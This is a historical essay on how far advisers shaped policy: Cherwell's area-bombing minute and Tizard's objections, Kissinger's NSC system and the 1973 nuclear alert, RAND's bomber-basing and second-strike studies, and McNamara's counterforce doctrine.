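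The calculation assumes that the fortieth ton does as much damage as the first, but Webster and Frankland point out that later bombs may fall on ruins. If 200,000 tons fell at random across the 58 towns, allowing for repeated hits would lower the number of homeless only to between about 13 and 18 million, still most of the inhabitants. The result depended much more on how many bombs reached the towns than on this assumption.

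Cherwell had less support for his claim about morale. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed, and that Hull had shown signs of strain after losing only a tenth of its houses. J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, scientists who had been surveying Hull and Birmingham, published their results on 8 April, nine days after Cherwell's minute. They found anxiety, but no breakdown of public order and no measurable effect on health. Bernal (1961), in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times', 27/4/61*, recalled that Cherwell took the modest effect on Birmingham as a reason to bomb German cities much more heavily. Heavier bombing might have worked where lighter bombing had failed, but the survey did not show that it would.

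### Tizard's and Blackett's objections

From 1935, Sir Henry Tizard, a chemist, led the committee that backed radar for Britain's air defence. He quarrelled with Lindemann there and lost much of his influence when Churchill came to power. On 20 April 1942 he answered the minute with his own calculations.

Tizard started from the official production programme, which left 8,115 bombers for Bomber Command. In his experience factories delivered no more than 85 per cent of such targets, so he expected about 7,000. He also noticed that if every new bomber flew its 14 missions, the enemy would have destroyed them all by the end of the period, leaving Britain's bomber force no larger than before, which he thought out of the question. For these two reasons he halved the tonnage. He then halved the share of bombs likely to hit the towns, because crews would be flying at night under heavy fire and their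 new radio navigation aid, Gee, had a limited range.

| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Bombs dropped on Germany | 400,000 tons | 200,000 tons |
| Share hitting built-up areas | 50% | 25% |
| Bombs hitting built-up areas | 200,000 tons | 50,000 tons |
| People made homeless, at Cherwell's rate | 20–40 million | 5–10 million |

These tonnages differ by a factor of four. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow later said that Tizard had found the estimate five times too high. According to Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation*, Patrick Blackett, the physicist who directed operational research for the navy, independently found it six times too high. Snow added that a postwar survey had found it ten times too high.

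The last figure has a doubtful origin. Zuckerman (1961), in *Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*, traced it to a lecture by Blackett and noted that the American bombing survey's report on housing did not mention Cherwell's overestimate. The survey reported that bombing had made about 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war. British and American bombers had by then dropped nearly 1.6 million tons, so each ton made about five people homeless, while Cherwell's figures imply 50 to 100. That comparison exaggerates his error, because crews aimed many of those bombs at oil plants, railways and targets outside Germany. He was certainly far too optimistic, but "ten times" is a rough judgement rather than a measurement from the survey.

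Tizard objected mainly because he believed the bombers would achieve more by attacking German submarines, and Blackett agreed. The Spectator (1965) observed that people often took Tizard's objection to be humanitarian, when it rested on a study of results. Tizard told Sir Archibald Sinclair, the minister responsible for the air force, that "I don't disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy". But he thought bombing could decide the war only with a front line of about 4,000 bombers, and in 1942 Bomber Command seldom had many more than 400. He warned that if Britain concentrated on bombing before it had such a force, it might "lose the war in other ways".

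Cherwell conceded a good deal in his reply. He said he had used the round figure of 10,000 bombers partly to spare the prime minister the arithmetic, and that even if Tizard's numbers were right, the effect on Germany would be "catastrophic". Tizard's objection was that damage on this scale would not decide the war by the middle of 1943, and he had never denied that bombing could do terrible damage.

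### Did the paper change the policy?

Snow made this quarrel famous in his 1960 lectures at Harvard, published in 1961 as *Science and Government*. In the first (*Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, 1960), he argued that in advanced societies "the cardinal choices are made by a handful of men in secret", often by men who do not understand what they are choosing. In his account, Tizard and Blackett were right but lost because Cherwell was Churchill's friend. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reports Snow as saying that people had even called Tizard a defeatist, in an atmosphere that smelled faintly of a witch hunt. Snow was open about having been Tizard's friend, and Tizard's family had given him the papers he worked from.

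The dates do not fit Snow's story well. On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before Cherwell's minute, the Air Ministry instructed Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, its main target. Portal added a note the next day to make clear that crews should aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Ministers had accepted the principle of area bombing in 1941. Noble Frankland, the official historian, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that the underlying doctrine came from Lord Trenchard, who had led the air force between the wars.

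The air force had its own estimates. On 2 April 1942, J.W. Baker, who directed bomber operations at the Air Ministry, compared Cherwell's tonnage with an estimate by the air commander Arthur Tedder and found little difference (Baker, 1942, *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*). Baker thought 250,000 tons would be enough.

Whether Bomber Command would get the aircraft was much less settled. The navy wanted long-range bombers for the Battle of the Atlantic, and on 25 February Sir Stafford Cripps, a new member of the War Cabinet, told Parliament that the bombing policy was under review. Sinclair and Portal therefore welcomed Cherwell's minute and called its calculations "simple, clear and convincing", though they listed four conditions that would have to hold. Webster and Frankland conclude that Cherwell "added little that was new" but did much to protect the bombing offensive at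 a dangerous moment, because of his position and timing. They note that the calculations seemed plausible only to people who already believed in the policy. This fits the historian Bruce Kuklick's wider argument that intellectuals more often justify policies than originate them.

The minute did not settle the argument, even as a defence of the bombers. Churchill sent it to the Defence Committee on 9 April, and a week later the government asked a judge, Sir John Singleton, to assess what bombing could achieve. He reported in May without reaching a firm conclusion. By then Bomber Command had burned much of Lübeck and Rostock, and on 30 May it sent about a thousand aircraft against Cologne. The official historians credit these raids with a decisive influence on policy. In September Churchill ordered Bomber Command expanded from 32 to 50 operational squadrons by the end of the year, although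 it also lost six squadrons to the air force's maritime arm during 1942. The minute therefore fails the test of adoption for area bombing. It may have helped Bomber Command keep its aircraft through the spring, but it was one influence among several.

Snow's argument about unequal access was stronger. Tizard sent his criticisms to Sinclair and to Cherwell himself, neither of whom had much reason to press them on Churchill. In a later appendix to the book, Snow said that his real point did not depend on Cherwell's mistakes. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics* quotes him as saying that a government should never again have a "scientific overlord", "whoever he is, whether he is the wisest scientist in the world". The Spectator (1962) complained that the public had ignored this question because the personal feud was more entertaining. Butt's inquiry complicates Snow's rule,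 since an adviser with less access might not have made the air force face its failure. Churchill lacked someone with equal access to check Cherwell's figures.

Area bombing continued until the spring of 1945. Frankland judged that the whole British bombing offensive did very little damage to Germany's ability to fight before July 1944 and a great deal afterwards. Cherwell left office when Churchill lost the 1945 election. According to The National Archives, the Central Statistical Office developed from three wartime bodies, including Cherwell's branch. The office gave the whole government a common set of figures and lasted until 1996.

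### Kissinger and the National Security Council

Cherwell had Churchill's trust but could not stop the chiefs of staff from reaching him. Kissinger came much closer to being a gatekeeper, largely through committee procedure. Congress had created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to bring the president together with the secretaries of state and defence. The president's assistant for national security ran the NSC's staff, did not need Senate confirmation, and had no legal authority to command anyone outside that staff.

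Nixon distrusted the State Department and wanted to direct foreign policy from the White House. After he won the 1968 election, he chose Kissinger, a Harvard professor who had worked for one of his Republican rivals, as national security adviser and asked him to redesign the NSC system. Under President Johnson, a State Department official had chaired the main committee below the council. State Department officials objected to losing that role, but Nixon signed Kissinger's plan on 20 January 1969, the day he took office.

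Under the new system, a policy question began as a National Security Study Memorandum, a written request for departments to study a problem and set out options. Kissinger usually signed these requests, so he influenced which questions the government asked and how it framed them. The departments' answer went to a review group he chaired, which could send it back for more work. The paper then went to the council or to Nixon, often with a covering memorandum in which Kissinger summarised the options and gave his own view. Nixon made the decision, and Kissinger's staff drafted the document informing the departments of it. Nixon's administration issued just over 200 study requests.

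Kissinger also came to chair committees on arms control, covert operations and crises. The minutes of the Washington Special Actions Group (1973), the crisis committee, record a meeting on October 19, 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war. Kissinger presided over senior officials from State and Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the CIA. They agreed, among other things, to move a nuclear submarine into the Mediterranean. Quandt (2023), who ran the NSC's Middle East office at the time, recalls that the group met almost every day.

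The new system gave Kissinger the departments' information and put him in the chair when they disagreed, without Nixon having to intervene each time. Kissinger later played down these arrangements in his memoir *White House Years*, attributing a presidential assistant's influence almost entirely to the president's confidence. Nixon could certainly have ignored the system or replaced Kissinger, but a president's confidence does not by itself give an adviser that information or that role.

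### The secret opening to China

In July 1971 Kissinger pretended to be ill during a visit to Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing, where he talked for two days with the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. The United States had never recognised the communist government, which took power in 1949. Nixon told his secretary of state, William Rogers, about the trip only when Kissinger was already on his way. On 15 July Nixon announced on television that he would visit China.

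Nixon had the idea of opening relations with China before Kissinger did. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1967 that the world could not leave China outside "the family of nations" forever, and within two weeks of taking office he asked Kissinger to explore better relations. Alexander Haig, then Kissinger's military assistant, recalled that Kissinger was sceptical at first. China also had reason to talk, since its troops fought Soviet forces on their shared border in 1969. Kissinger carried out the policy and shaped its details. In Beijing he assured Zhou that Washington did not seek "two Chinas", a sensitive commitment about Taiwan that the State Department had no chance to review. Secrecy also kept American supporters of Taiwan from organising against the visit. The policy continued after both men left office, and President Carter established full diplomatic relations in 1979.

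### The alert of 24–25 October 1973

Kissinger became secretary of state in September 1973 and kept his White House post. He now had formal authority over American diplomacy, but not over the armed forces. Two weeks later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

On 20 October Nixon forced out the special prosecutor investigating him over the Watergate scandal, while Kissinger flew to Moscow to negotiate a ceasefire. Nixon instructed him to seek a joint American-Soviet effort to enforce a wider peace settlement. Kissinger was shocked and refused, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The group also says he gave Israel a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire he had just negotiated. Israeli forces went on to trap Egypt's Third Army.

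On the evening of the 24th, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon proposing that the two countries send troops together to enforce the ceasefire, and adding that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if the United States refused. Kissinger telephoned Haig, by now Nixon's chief of staff, and asked whether to wake the president. Haig said no. The call survives in Kissinger's telephone transcripts, which the Office of the Historian's *Sources for the Foreign Relations Series* ranks among the most important records of the war.

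Kissinger then chaired a meeting in the White House that lasted until about two in the morning. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, attended with Haig, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the director of the CIA. By law, the members of the NSC were the president, the vice-president and the secretaries of state and defence. Nixon was absent and the vice-presidency was vacant, so Kissinger and Schlesinger were the only statutory members present. Before midnight the group had raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. It also approved a reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name.

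Accounts differ on who made the decision. The National Security Archive names Schlesinger and Kissinger. The Nixon Foundation (2014) credits Nixon, quoting his memoir, which says he told Haig that Haig and Kissinger should plan a firm response and that even the shock of an alert might be needed. Haig may have spoken to Nixon that night, so the two accounts do not completely conflict. Nixon approved the alert in the morning, hours after forces had begun moving. Even if he had spoken to Haig, he was not there to hear or question the options.

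In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who knows too little to choose accepts a subordinate's proposal. Here the superior, Nixon, was not in the room, and the only remaining check was whether the others agreed. Kissinger pushed for the alert, but the decision was collective, and Schlesinger's agreement mattered most because he had the legal authority over the armed forces that Kissinger lacked.

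Kissinger had helped use an alert as a signal before, in October 1969, when he belonged to a small White House group that directed a secret nuclear alert. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked that he and the senior commanders at least be told its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) recounts that the CIA saw no sign of serious Soviet concern.

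It is unclear how much the 1973 alert achieved. The Soviet leadership decided not to respond, and the main result was that Brezhnev delayed a speech to a peace congress by a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. The alert may have deterred a Soviet intervention, or Moscow may never have seriously planned one. American officials may have had more reason for alarm than Brezhnev's letter alone, since declassified CIA briefings reported by JTA, a Jewish news agency, suggest they also feared that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, calls the episode "probably the most dangerous moment" of the later Cold War in an article on the history site Bunk. If Brezhnev had answered with his own alert, the American group would have had to decide its next step without Nixon.

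### What checked Kissinger

On 7 November 1973, two weeks after the alert, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. It requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and to withdraw them within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves. Congress was reacting mainly to Vietnam and the secret bombing of Cambodia. The law has no rules about advisers, and it would probably not have covered the alert, because no American forces entered combat. Later presidents have usually filed the reports while disputing that Congress can bind them.

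Congressional inquiries reached Kissinger more directly. He had not had to testify as a White House assistant, but he did as secretary of state. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church reported that Nixon had secretly ordered the CIA to promote a coup in Chile in 1970. Kissinger knew of the order, but the committee he chaired to review covert operations never discussed it. Review by a committee is of little use as a check if the president and the chairman can bypass it. In November 1975 a House committee under Otis Pike voted to cite Kissinger for contempt because he had withheld documents on covert action, then dropped the matter after a compromise. Congress had already passed a law in December 1974 that required the president to approve important covert operations personally and report them to its committees.

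President Ford removed Kissinger as national security adviser on 3 November 1975, in a reshuffle that also removed Schlesinger. Ford needed to show that he was in charge, and conservatives who disliked Kissinger's policy towards the Soviet Union were preparing to oppose Ford in the next election. Kissinger remained secretary of state until January 1977, and his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, became national security adviser. Kissinger therefore lost control of the NSC staff, but his successor's views were not very different from his own.

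The national security adviser's office kept much of the power Kissinger had gathered. Carter and Reagan let the departments chair some committees again, but in 1989 Scowcroft returned as adviser under George H. W. Bush and chaired a committee of the cabinet members concerned with foreign policy. Later presidents kept that committee. No one after Kissinger was both national security adviser and secretary of state until May 2025, when President Trump made Secretary of State Marco Rubio the acting adviser.

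## How far did RAND's analysts set American nuclear strategy?

Cherwell and Kissinger each owed their influence to one leader's trust, but RAND's analysts, based in Santa Monica, seldom met a president or a secretary of defence during the 1950s. They had a standing contract with the US Air Force, access to many of its secrets, and enough time to spend two years on one question. Some became famous for teaching Americans how to think about nuclear war, but historians disagree about how much they changed what the government did.

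RAND began as a group of scientists and engineers at Douglas Aircraft. Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history RAND published in 2021, traces the group to General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces and suggested that Douglas form it to help the service prepare for new technology. The two sides signed a contract on 1 March 1946, and the group's first report was a design for a satellite. In May 1948 the group became an independent non-profit corporation sponsored by the Air Force.

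The Air Force had practical reasons to listen to RAND. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Air Force had to plan for a war in which both sides had atomic bombs, and nobody had experience of such a war. RAND could also help it compete for money. The historian Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles*, according to an Independent Institute review, that RAND's analysts soon used economic methods to make the case for more military spending, especially for the Air Force.

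RAND did not persuade the Air Force to rely on nuclear bombers. *Building a strategic air force*, an official history (Moody, 1995), dates the decision to build a strong atomic striking force to the end of 1947, before RAND became independent. It was less clear where the bombers should be based and what they should attack.

### The bomber-basing study

In 1951 Colonel Harold Maddux, who handled bases on the Air Force staff, asked RAND how best to base the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the nuclear striking force. Most of them would soon be B-47s, which could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets were from 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States.

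Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics department, offered the question to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had managed quality control in a wartime factory. Wohlstetter told the story in an interview with the US defence secretary's history office (OSD Historical Office, 1986). He first thought the problem was dull logistics, but after a weekend he decided that it contained almost every question he had about a nuclear force.

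The Air Force had asked how to get bombers to their targets. Wohlstetter's team also asked how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack and what it would cost to protect them. RAND specialised in systems analysis, which compares whole plans for reaching a goal by their cost and effect.

The team also changed the assumptions about how the Soviets would attack. Official planners generally assumed that the Soviets would send everything they had straight over the North Pole at cities and factories. Planners thought of this as the worst case, but it was rather a good one for SAC because it would give about five hours' warning. Wohlstetter pointed out that the bombers could move and Detroit could not, so a sensible attacker would first send a force around the radar to catch the bombers on the ground, and attack Detroit later.

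*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), began with the Air Force's earlier plan for 1956. Under that plan, most of about 1,600 B-47s would be on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready ones would move overseas and fight from about 70 bases. The team thought this plan was extremely vulnerable and compared four alternatives.

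| Where the bombers operate from | How they reach their targets | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union, with better defences | Short flights | Reasonable only if the Soviets use few atomic bombs against the bases |
| Overseas bases further back | Longer flights, with more refuelling | The worst choice, both expensive and exposed |
| The United States | Refuelling in the air | Safer, but a campaign costs 3.2 times as much as with refuelling on the ground |
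| The United States | Short refuelling stops at overseas bases, with some tankers | Cheapest, and the least sensitive to the size of a Soviet attack |

A B-47 force with tankers cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200, because each extra tanker added less range than the one before. Refuelling on the ground abroad was much cheaper, adding about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing, not counting base defence. Keeping the wing permanently overseas added more than 50 per cent in peacetime.

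Bases close to the enemy were also easier to attack. Five-sixths of the planned overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, and most would have too little warning to fly their bombers away. The team expected a single 40-kiloton bomb, about twice as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft on most bases. Bombers in the United States were in danger too. If the Soviets used 120 bombs against SAC, it could lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers with too little warning, and less than 20 per cent with adequate warning.

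Defending the overseas bases with more radar, more interceptors and blast protection would have raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent, but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35 per cent. Against 30 Soviet bombs, this improved overseas system was cheaper than refuelling in the air. Against 120 bombs it cost about as much, and nobody knew how many the Soviets would have by 1956. Bombers that landed only to refuel, for two or three hours at irregular times, would be hard to catch however many bombs the Soviets had, so the case for refuelling stops depended much less on guessing Soviet strength.

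The team acknowledged that its comparison took the planned bombers as given and that most of its calculations used only one set of targets, Soviet industry. Overseas operating bases would do better against an advancing army, because the targets would change quickly. Wohlstetter did not want to give up bases abroad, and he called them indispensable in a later reply to a critic, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*.

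### Ninety briefings

Wohlstetter recalled giving about ninety briefings on the study, to every directorate of the Air Force staff and many commands in the field. These gave officers many chances to find mistakes. RAND's follow-up report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), lists an Air Force committee's analysis of the study, completed in September 1953.

Wohlstetter kept the results inside the Air Force. When the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which served the whole Defense Department, heard about the study and asked for a briefing, a colonel told him to give one without revealing anything. Wohlstetter covered a board with formulas and left his audience looking dazed. He explained that the decision belonged to the Air Force, which had not yet had time to consider it. His silence also kept the finding from the Navy, which was competing with the Air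 Force for money and, he thought, would have brought up the bombers' vulnerability if it had known.

Wohlstetter and his colleagues noted that by April 1954 the Air Force no longer expected all its medium bombers to operate from overseas. It planned for some to fly from the United States and stop at bases abroad on the way. Wohlstetter later said his study had brought about a major change in war plans. The dates fit his claim, since he had been briefing the Air Force since 1953.

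However, R-266 attributes the revisions to the growing Soviet stockpile and says that the Air Force already planned to use its heavy bombers roughly as the team recommended. In 1986 Wohlstetter recalled that the Air Force and Navy had argued about bombers without even hinting at the question of whether SAC would survive an attack. But R-266 describes SAC's existing plan for flying its bombers to safety. Vick and Ashby write that three senior generals had concluded as early as 1945 that the atomic bomb called for an air force constantly on alert.

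The Air Force only partly followed the study's most distinctive advice, which was to refuel bombers on the ground. *Bomber* (Meilinger, 2012), a history of SAC, says that SAC built hundreds of tankers so that its bombers would not need vulnerable bases in Europe. This was closer to the air-refueling system that Wohlstetter's team had rejected as too expensive. From 1957 SAC also kept some B-47s on alert overseas. The study probably hastened the end of the plan to fight from foreign bases, but SAC might well have brought most of its bombers home without the study.

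### A force that could strike second

Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defences the first study had recommended for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning.

The follow-up report, R-290, which appeared in September 1956, argued that a country deters an attack only with the weapons that would survive it. For example, a country with 1,000 bombers parked in the open might have 10 per cent of them left after a surprise attack and could retaliate with 100. A country with 300 well-protected bombers might have 60 per cent left and could retaliate with 180, although its air force would look far weaker in peacetime. Strategists use the term "second-strike force" for weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

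A large, unprotected force may even invite an attack. If each side can destroy the other's bombers on the ground, the one that strikes first wins, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike quickly. The RAND team thought that both the United States and the Soviet Union could protect their forces, and that this would make war less likely.

R-290 recommended about fifty measures, including more radar to the south, faster take-offs, spare airfields and shelters for aircraft. They would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and the government needed to commit less than $60 million of that immediately. Wohlstetter later said that "fail-safe" had been one of the main recommendations. Under this procedure, bombers take off on a warning but turn back at a set point unless they receive a definite order to continue, so SAC can react to a doubtful warning without starting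 a war.

Others had already stated the aim. R-290 quoted the secretary of the Air Force, Donald Quarles, on the need to be able to retaliate after a sudden atomic attack, and noted that a presidential commission had said much the same in 1948. RAND added the calculation that the planned force would probably be unable to retaliate. The team also explained that SAC usually launched a devastating counterattack in official war games because the rules often assumed it would get enough warning.

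The Air Force accepted R-290 much faster than it had accepted R-266, but this time some of the measures also needed approval from the secretary of defence and the National Security Council. Wohlstetter briefed the secretary, Charles Wilson, with several senior generals present. Wilson told Wohlstetter that he had forgotten about the overseas bases, and Wohlstetter concluded that Wilson had not understood any of it. Quarles, who also attended, later asked to hear the briefing again. Wohlstetter began the second briefing with quotations from Quarles's speeches, and Quarles said that the president had to hear it. About two weeks later, Quarles decided that President Eisenhower's health was too poor for him to be briefed.

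Wohlstetter recalled all this thirty years later, and he got at least one detail wrong. He placed the episode after Eisenhower's abdominal surgery and before his heart attack, but the heart attack came first, in September 1955, and the surgery followed in June 1956. Also, Quarles may have been politely ending the matter.

### The Gaither report and the missile gap

RAND got another chance through a personal connection. In 1957 a panel of outside experts began studying civil defence for the National Security Council. Its chairman, Rowan Gaither, also chaired RAND's board of trustees and had heard Wohlstetter present both studies. When Gaither asked what the panel should consider, Wohlstetter told him that protecting SAC was easier than protecting cities and that there was no real deterrent unless SAC was protected. Gaither added the subject to the agenda. Several RAND analysts, including Andrew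 Marshall and Herman Kahn, worked with the panel. A long appendix to its report quoted R-290 extensively.

The panel reported in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. It gave priority to protecting SAC and proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, roughly half of it for fallout shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of the programme, but in January 1958 he asked Congress for money to spread SAC's bombers over more bases and to build radars that could detect missiles. After Sputnik, he might have done so even without the panel's report.

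News of the secret report soon reached the press and strengthened the mistaken belief in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Intelligence estimates predicted that it could have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The United States was in fact well ahead. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25.

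R-290 had called this kind of comparison irrelevant to deterrence. A few Soviet missiles could seriously threaten American bombers that were crowded together and had no warning, while a large number might not seriously threaten bombers that were well protected. The false alarm therefore did not refute the argument for a second-strike force, but it weakened the claim that the danger was urgent. Wohlstetter got all his intelligence from the Air Force. His team thought it was being cautious by assuming that Soviet forces were weaker than the Air Force estimated, but this did little to prevent error if the estimates were far too high.

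### Counterforce under McNamara

Kennedy's election gave RAND much better access to the government above the Air Force. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defence, hired several of its analysts. He also made Wohlstetter his representative on a committee, led by former secretary of state Dean Acheson, that reviewed policy in Europe. Acheson had admired "The Delicate Balance of Terror", Wohlstetter's January 1959 *Foreign Affairs* article on second-strike forces. Wohlstetter refused a government job because he thought daily business would leave him no time to question what the government was asking. He also refused to meet McNamara more often because he feared McNamara would no longer be able to tell Wohlstetter's careful conclusions from his hunches.

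McNamara inherited a nuclear war plan called the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. It combined Soviet and Chinese bases and cities into one set of targets, and the United States could launch about 3,400 weapons at them if it had a little over a day to prepare. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at RAND, proposed a form of counterforce, or aiming nuclear weapons at an enemy's military forces rather than its cities. If the United States spared Soviet cities at first but kept enough weapons to destroy them later, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American cities.

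According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Hitch and another RAND analyst, Alain Enthoven, arranged Kaufmann's briefing of McNamara on 10 February 1961. The website also says that McNamara had already visited SAC's headquarters and left determined to change the plan. *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) says that McNamara made counterforce the official doctrine in the same month as the briefing.

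The Air Force had been arguing for something similar for years. In February 1954 its chief of staff, Nathan Twining, said that the Air Force could now aim to disarm an enemy directly instead of destroying him. Kaufmann added the idea of deliberately sparing cities and using the threat of attacking them to bargain.

McNamara had also heard advice against relying on counterforce. On 26 January the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group briefed him on a report, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which concluded that counterforce alone could not reliably prevent unacceptable damage to the United States, even if the United States struck first. In the spring, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the White House complained that a Pentagon policy draft did not deal adequately with the problems of counterforce.

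The revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect in 1962. It gave the president more choices, including holding back attacks on cities, and aimed only 18 per cent of the weapons at cities and industry. McNamara explained the doctrine to NATO ministers in a secret speech in Athens in May. In June he gave nearly the same speech at the University of Michigan, without the classified figures. European governments, especially the French, disliked the doctrine because they wanted an attack on Europe to trigger a full American nuclear response automatically.

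Kaufmann wrote speeches for McNamara and later defence secretaries, but did not think the United States could sensibly fight a nuclear war. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a thesis on Kaufmann's career, argues that he preferred to spend money on conventional forces and was never fully convinced by the nuclear scenarios he helped to describe.

His doctrine also conflicted with R-290, which had treated well-protected forces on both sides as the main source of stability. Counterforce works best when the enemy's weapons are easy to destroy, and better in a first strike than in retaliation, because retaliation can't destroy missiles the enemy has already fired. McNamara could have found support at RAND for either policy.

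In December 1963 McNamara turned to assured destruction, the ability to inflict a set level of damage on an attacker after absorbing its first strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine says his reasons are not entirely clear, but one was that the services, especially the Air Force, could use counterforce to justify bigger budgets, since every new Soviet missile was another target. Wohlstetter thought the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shaken McNamara so badly that he could no longer bear to plan for a nuclear war. Both explanations may be right, though Wohlstetter was hardly a neutral judge of McNamara's reaction, since he had advised officials during the crisis and believed that war had never been close.

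McNamara announced the new doctrine in 1965 but did not change SIOP-63. For the rest of his time in office, the United States publicly threatened to destroy Soviet society while aiming most of its weapons at Soviet forces. In 1974 James Schlesinger, who had worked at RAND before he became secretary of defence, made limited attacks on military targets an explicit part of American policy again.

### Did RAND set the strategy or justify it?

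The journalist Fred Kaplan argued in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that RAND played a decisive role in American nuclear strategy. In a passage quoted by Vick and Ashby, he says that the atmosphere at RAND led to a doctrine of nuclear deterrence and war-fighting, and that RAND spread the idea that its way of thinking about the bomb was the only legitimate one. Kaplan was critical of this influence, and Li reports that he thought the strategists relied too heavily on calculation when they had very little data.

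Kuklick is much more sceptical about their influence. According to *Blind Oracles*, a review of his book in Origins, he argues that Eisenhower had little use for RAND's ideas and that even the Air Force usually ignored them unless they supported a request for more money. Kennedy's government listened to strategists more, but Kuklick thinks they mainly justified policies that politicians wanted for other reasons. In *Presidents often lean on intellectuals for advice*, he makes the narrower claim that in some administrations they had little effect on policy, "or less, in any case, than was widely believed".

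The evidence on Eisenhower mostly supports Kuklick. R-290 stalled before it reached him, and he rejected most of the Gaither programme. Kuklick's view of the Air Force is harder to reconcile with the two studies. Neither asked for a larger bomber force, and R-290 declined to say how many B-52s the country needed. The Air Force still accepted R-290's recommendations on warning, shelter and readiness, probably partly because RAND had kept the embarrassing first study from the Air Force's rivals. RAND's influence on Air Force operations is therefore fairly well supported, even if the Air Force was already moving in the same direction.

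RAND's effect on doctrine was smaller than Kaplan suggests. McNamara chose counterforce after hearing serious objections, and the war plan included Kaufmann's idea of sparing cities. But McNamara already wanted an alternative to the old plan and abandoned counterforce within three years, and the Air Force had long favoured military targets. Counterforce may have survived in the actual plan as much because the Air Force preferred it as because Kaufmann argued for it.

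RAND's vocabulary lasted longer than McNamara's version of counterforce. In the 1970s and 1980s, supporters of more accurate American missiles warned that a Soviet first strike could destroy the existing ones in their silos. Opponents replied that the new missiles would make the Soviets fear an American first strike. Both sides were asking which weapons would survive an attack, a question R-290 had addressed. Some of these ideas came from outside RAND. Bernard Brodie had set out the basic case for deterrence at Yale in 1946, before he joined RAND.

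Even with a shared vocabulary, governments could make choices that Wohlstetter's team might have found odd. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's former deputy, reported that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of America's missile silos. Three years later the United States began putting its newest missile, the Peacekeeper, into existing silos. American bombers and submarines could still have retaliated, and no proposal for basing the missile more safely had won enough political support.

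## What did McNamara's systems analysts change, and what survived them?

In 1959 the economist Alain Enthoven worried that he and his colleagues at RAND were doing good studies that ended up in the files. As Enthoven recalled in an *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he complained to his department head, Charles Hitch, and Hitch suggested that he take a year's leave to see the Pentagon from the inside. Enthoven started there in May 1960. After President Kennedy chose Robert McNamara as secretary of defence that winter, McNamara made Hitch his comptroller, the official in charge of the budget, and Hitch telephoned Enthoven almost at once. Within a year they were drafting the papers McNamara used to decide what all the armed services would buy.

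### How the analysts gained control in 1961

McNamara had legal powers that the first secretaries of defence had lacked. When Congress created the post in 1947, it left each service largely to run itself. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* (Basha i Novosejt, 2019) reports that the service chiefs ignored President Truman's budget ceiling and gave the first secretary, James Forrestal, separate budgets. The Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 placed the Army, Navy and Air Force under the secretary's "direction, authority and control". It still let the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, take their own recommendations to Congress.

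McNamara's predecessor, Thomas Gates, had the same powers under the Act and made little use of them, so the Act alone does not explain the change. The political scientist Richard Neustadt told Kennedy that the "central defect" of the secretary's office was its lack of civilian advisers. Robert Lovett, a former secretary who recommended McNamara for the job, wanted an "analytical statistician" to cut out duplication.

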